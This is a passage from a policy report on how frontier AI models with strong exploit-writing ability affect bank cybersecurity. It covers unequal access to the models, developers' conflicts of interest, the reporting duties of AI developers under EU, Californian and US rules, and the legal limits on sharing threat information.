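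Executive Order 14409, the June order that also created the clearing house, then mentioned American community banks. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that their trade association welcomed it, but the headline overstates the order. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to issue, within 30 days, directives and guidance to help such banks get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". It gives no bank a right to a model and sets no date for access.

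The order also gives the government first access. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Nolan reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework or the list of partners. A community bank therefore can't check whether its main software supplier has early access. In a September letter organised by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

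European banks have a different problem, because another country's government can end their access to frontier models. The ESRB concludes that EU institutions cannot assume they will get early access to future models, and that this gap in access could become permanent. The ESRB compares possible restrictions with past export controls on encryption and current ones on advanced semiconductors. If investors came to think European banks were less well defended, the banks could face higher funding costs and lose business to other regions. Poorer countries may be worse off still. Adrian and colleagues point out that these countries run the same shared software with fewer defensive resources and less access to frontier tools.

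Unequal access is easier to defend if the first users also protect others. When JPMorgan Chase scans software that only it uses, its customers benefit. If the company that runs payment systems for 300 community banks scans its own code, all 300 benefit without needing a security team that can operate the model. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests giving software suppliers and security companies access before defenders who protect only themselves. A core banking supplier should therefore usually get access before a large bank.

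Some of the benefit also spreads without anyone planning it. Mosk studied independent researchers who earn money by finding flaws in other companies' software. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. The excluded companies got more help from human researchers, but few of those researchers would see a bank's in-house code.

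A small bank could also get results from a powerful model without using it itself. In one scheme that *Asymmetry by Design* outlines, a government or other trusted operator keeps the model under tight control and uses it to run simulated attacks for others. This is close to a threat-led test, with the operator as the red team. Supervisors could offer it first to banks too small for a full test, if the operator followed the same rules on scope and stopping as in a threat-led test.

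*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends ending defenders' head start when they reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise release them. For banks, the head start might end once suppliers serving 80% of them have scanned their products and released the urgent fixes. It would also need a final date, because slow suppliers could otherwise keep everyone waiting while open models catch up. AISI estimated in July that open models lag by four to seven months, which suggests a limit of about three months.

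### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic warns banks about what Mythos can do and also sells them Mythos to deal with it, so a frightening warning can be good for sales. Independent tests have largely confirmed what Anthropic said about the model's skill at writing exploits, but the same incentive will apply to its next announcement. A developer that expects an order like June's export directive also has a reason to understate what its next model can do.

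The route's independent check reduces both problems, as long as the coordinator, not the developer, writes the notice. The notice should also describe the protection a bank needs, such as a second proof of identity, without recommending a product.

Outside auditors may help counter the temptation to say too little. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, an independent auditor or evaluator would check each company's controls (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of manipulating the test. An equivalent duty would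 let AI auditors warn an authority when a developer hides a worrying result.

A supervisor faces a conflict because it asks a bank to admit a weakness and can then punish the bank for having it. The EU tests reduce this conflict by giving no pass or fail and by encouraging authorities to keep test managers separate from the bank's supervisors, who normally see only a summary of the findings and the repair plan. These measures don't give banks immunity, but the separation is worth copying, and it is one reason to have banks report flaws to a clearing house or cyber agency instead of to their supervisor.

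The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides stronger protection. It generally bars governments from using threat information shared under it to take enforcement action against the company that sent it. But the Act covers technical details of threats and defences, so it might not protect a bank's account of its slow patching, and it may soon expire.

### What developers must report

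The EU imposes the broadest duties. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must notify the European Commission about them and assess and reduce their risks (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

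The AI Office receives evaluation results mainly through the Act's voluntary code of practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories send the Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

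California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A high score on a hacking test would not by itself count as a critical safety incident.

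The American federal commitments of 2026 are voluntary. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, and Mascellino reports that the September accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

| Rule or commitment | What developers report | Who receives it | Does it reach financial supervisors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Possibly |
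| EU code of practice | Risk report before market launch | AI Office | Not automatically |
| California's SB 53 | Critical incidents; summaries of internal risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the office passes it on |
| US order, June 2026 | Early access to the model, voluntarily | Federal agencies | The Treasury takes part, but the order does not mention bank supervisors |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Results of internal and external checks | The company's board | No |

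None of these rules requires a developer to send evaluation results to a financial supervisor. The June order provides for a classified test of models' hacking ability, but it mentions only AI developers and researchers as recipients of the assessments. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the agency's central role in the process, which makes wide circulation less likely.

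The EU has the easiest gap to close, because the information already reaches a public body, the AI Office. The code lets national authorities ask the Office for a model's documentation when this is strictly necessary (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Some financial supervisors may qualify, since the Act gives them a role in overseeing high-risk AI systems that banks use. A standing agreement would be quicker than individual requests. Under it, the AI Office could send the ECB and its national counterparts a short extract on hacking ability whenever a developer files a report. Even this would often come late, because the report is due only before market launch, and by then a developer may have used the model internally for weeks.

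### Legal limits on sharing

Supervisory secrecy mostly restricts what supervisors can send back. EU banking law generally lets them publish confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that does not identify a bank, though they can exchange more with certain other authorities. For example, the ECB could tell AISI that network barriers stopped an attack at 30 banks, but it could not simply forward the banks' action plans. To get more detail, the coordinator could ask banks directly to volunteer technical facts about their own defences.

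Liability can discourage both sending and receiving a warning. A bank that got a notice and did nothing would have a harder time in court after a break-in. Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that banks may have to decide whether they need Mythos or a similar tool to show a legally sufficient level of care. If courts took that view, a bank without access could be held to a standard it could not meet. The coordinator could also be liable if a mistaken notice led 140 banks to block genuine payments. Legislators could protect organisations that issue notices in good faith, and could also protect those who file reports, as the Commission has begun to do in its template for serious AI incidents. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether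 that will hold in practice.

Competition law is easier to satisfy if banks share only technical information. DORA explicitly allows financial institutions to exchange threat information within trusted groups, as long as they respect business confidentiality and competition rules. Banks can safely tell each other that a supplier's payment software has a flaw and that a certain filter stops the attack. But if eight of them agreed to drop the supplier, or to demand the same price cut, they could be breaking the law. In the United States, the 2015 Act exempts qualifying exchanges of threat information from antitrust law, but that protection would end if the Act lapsed.
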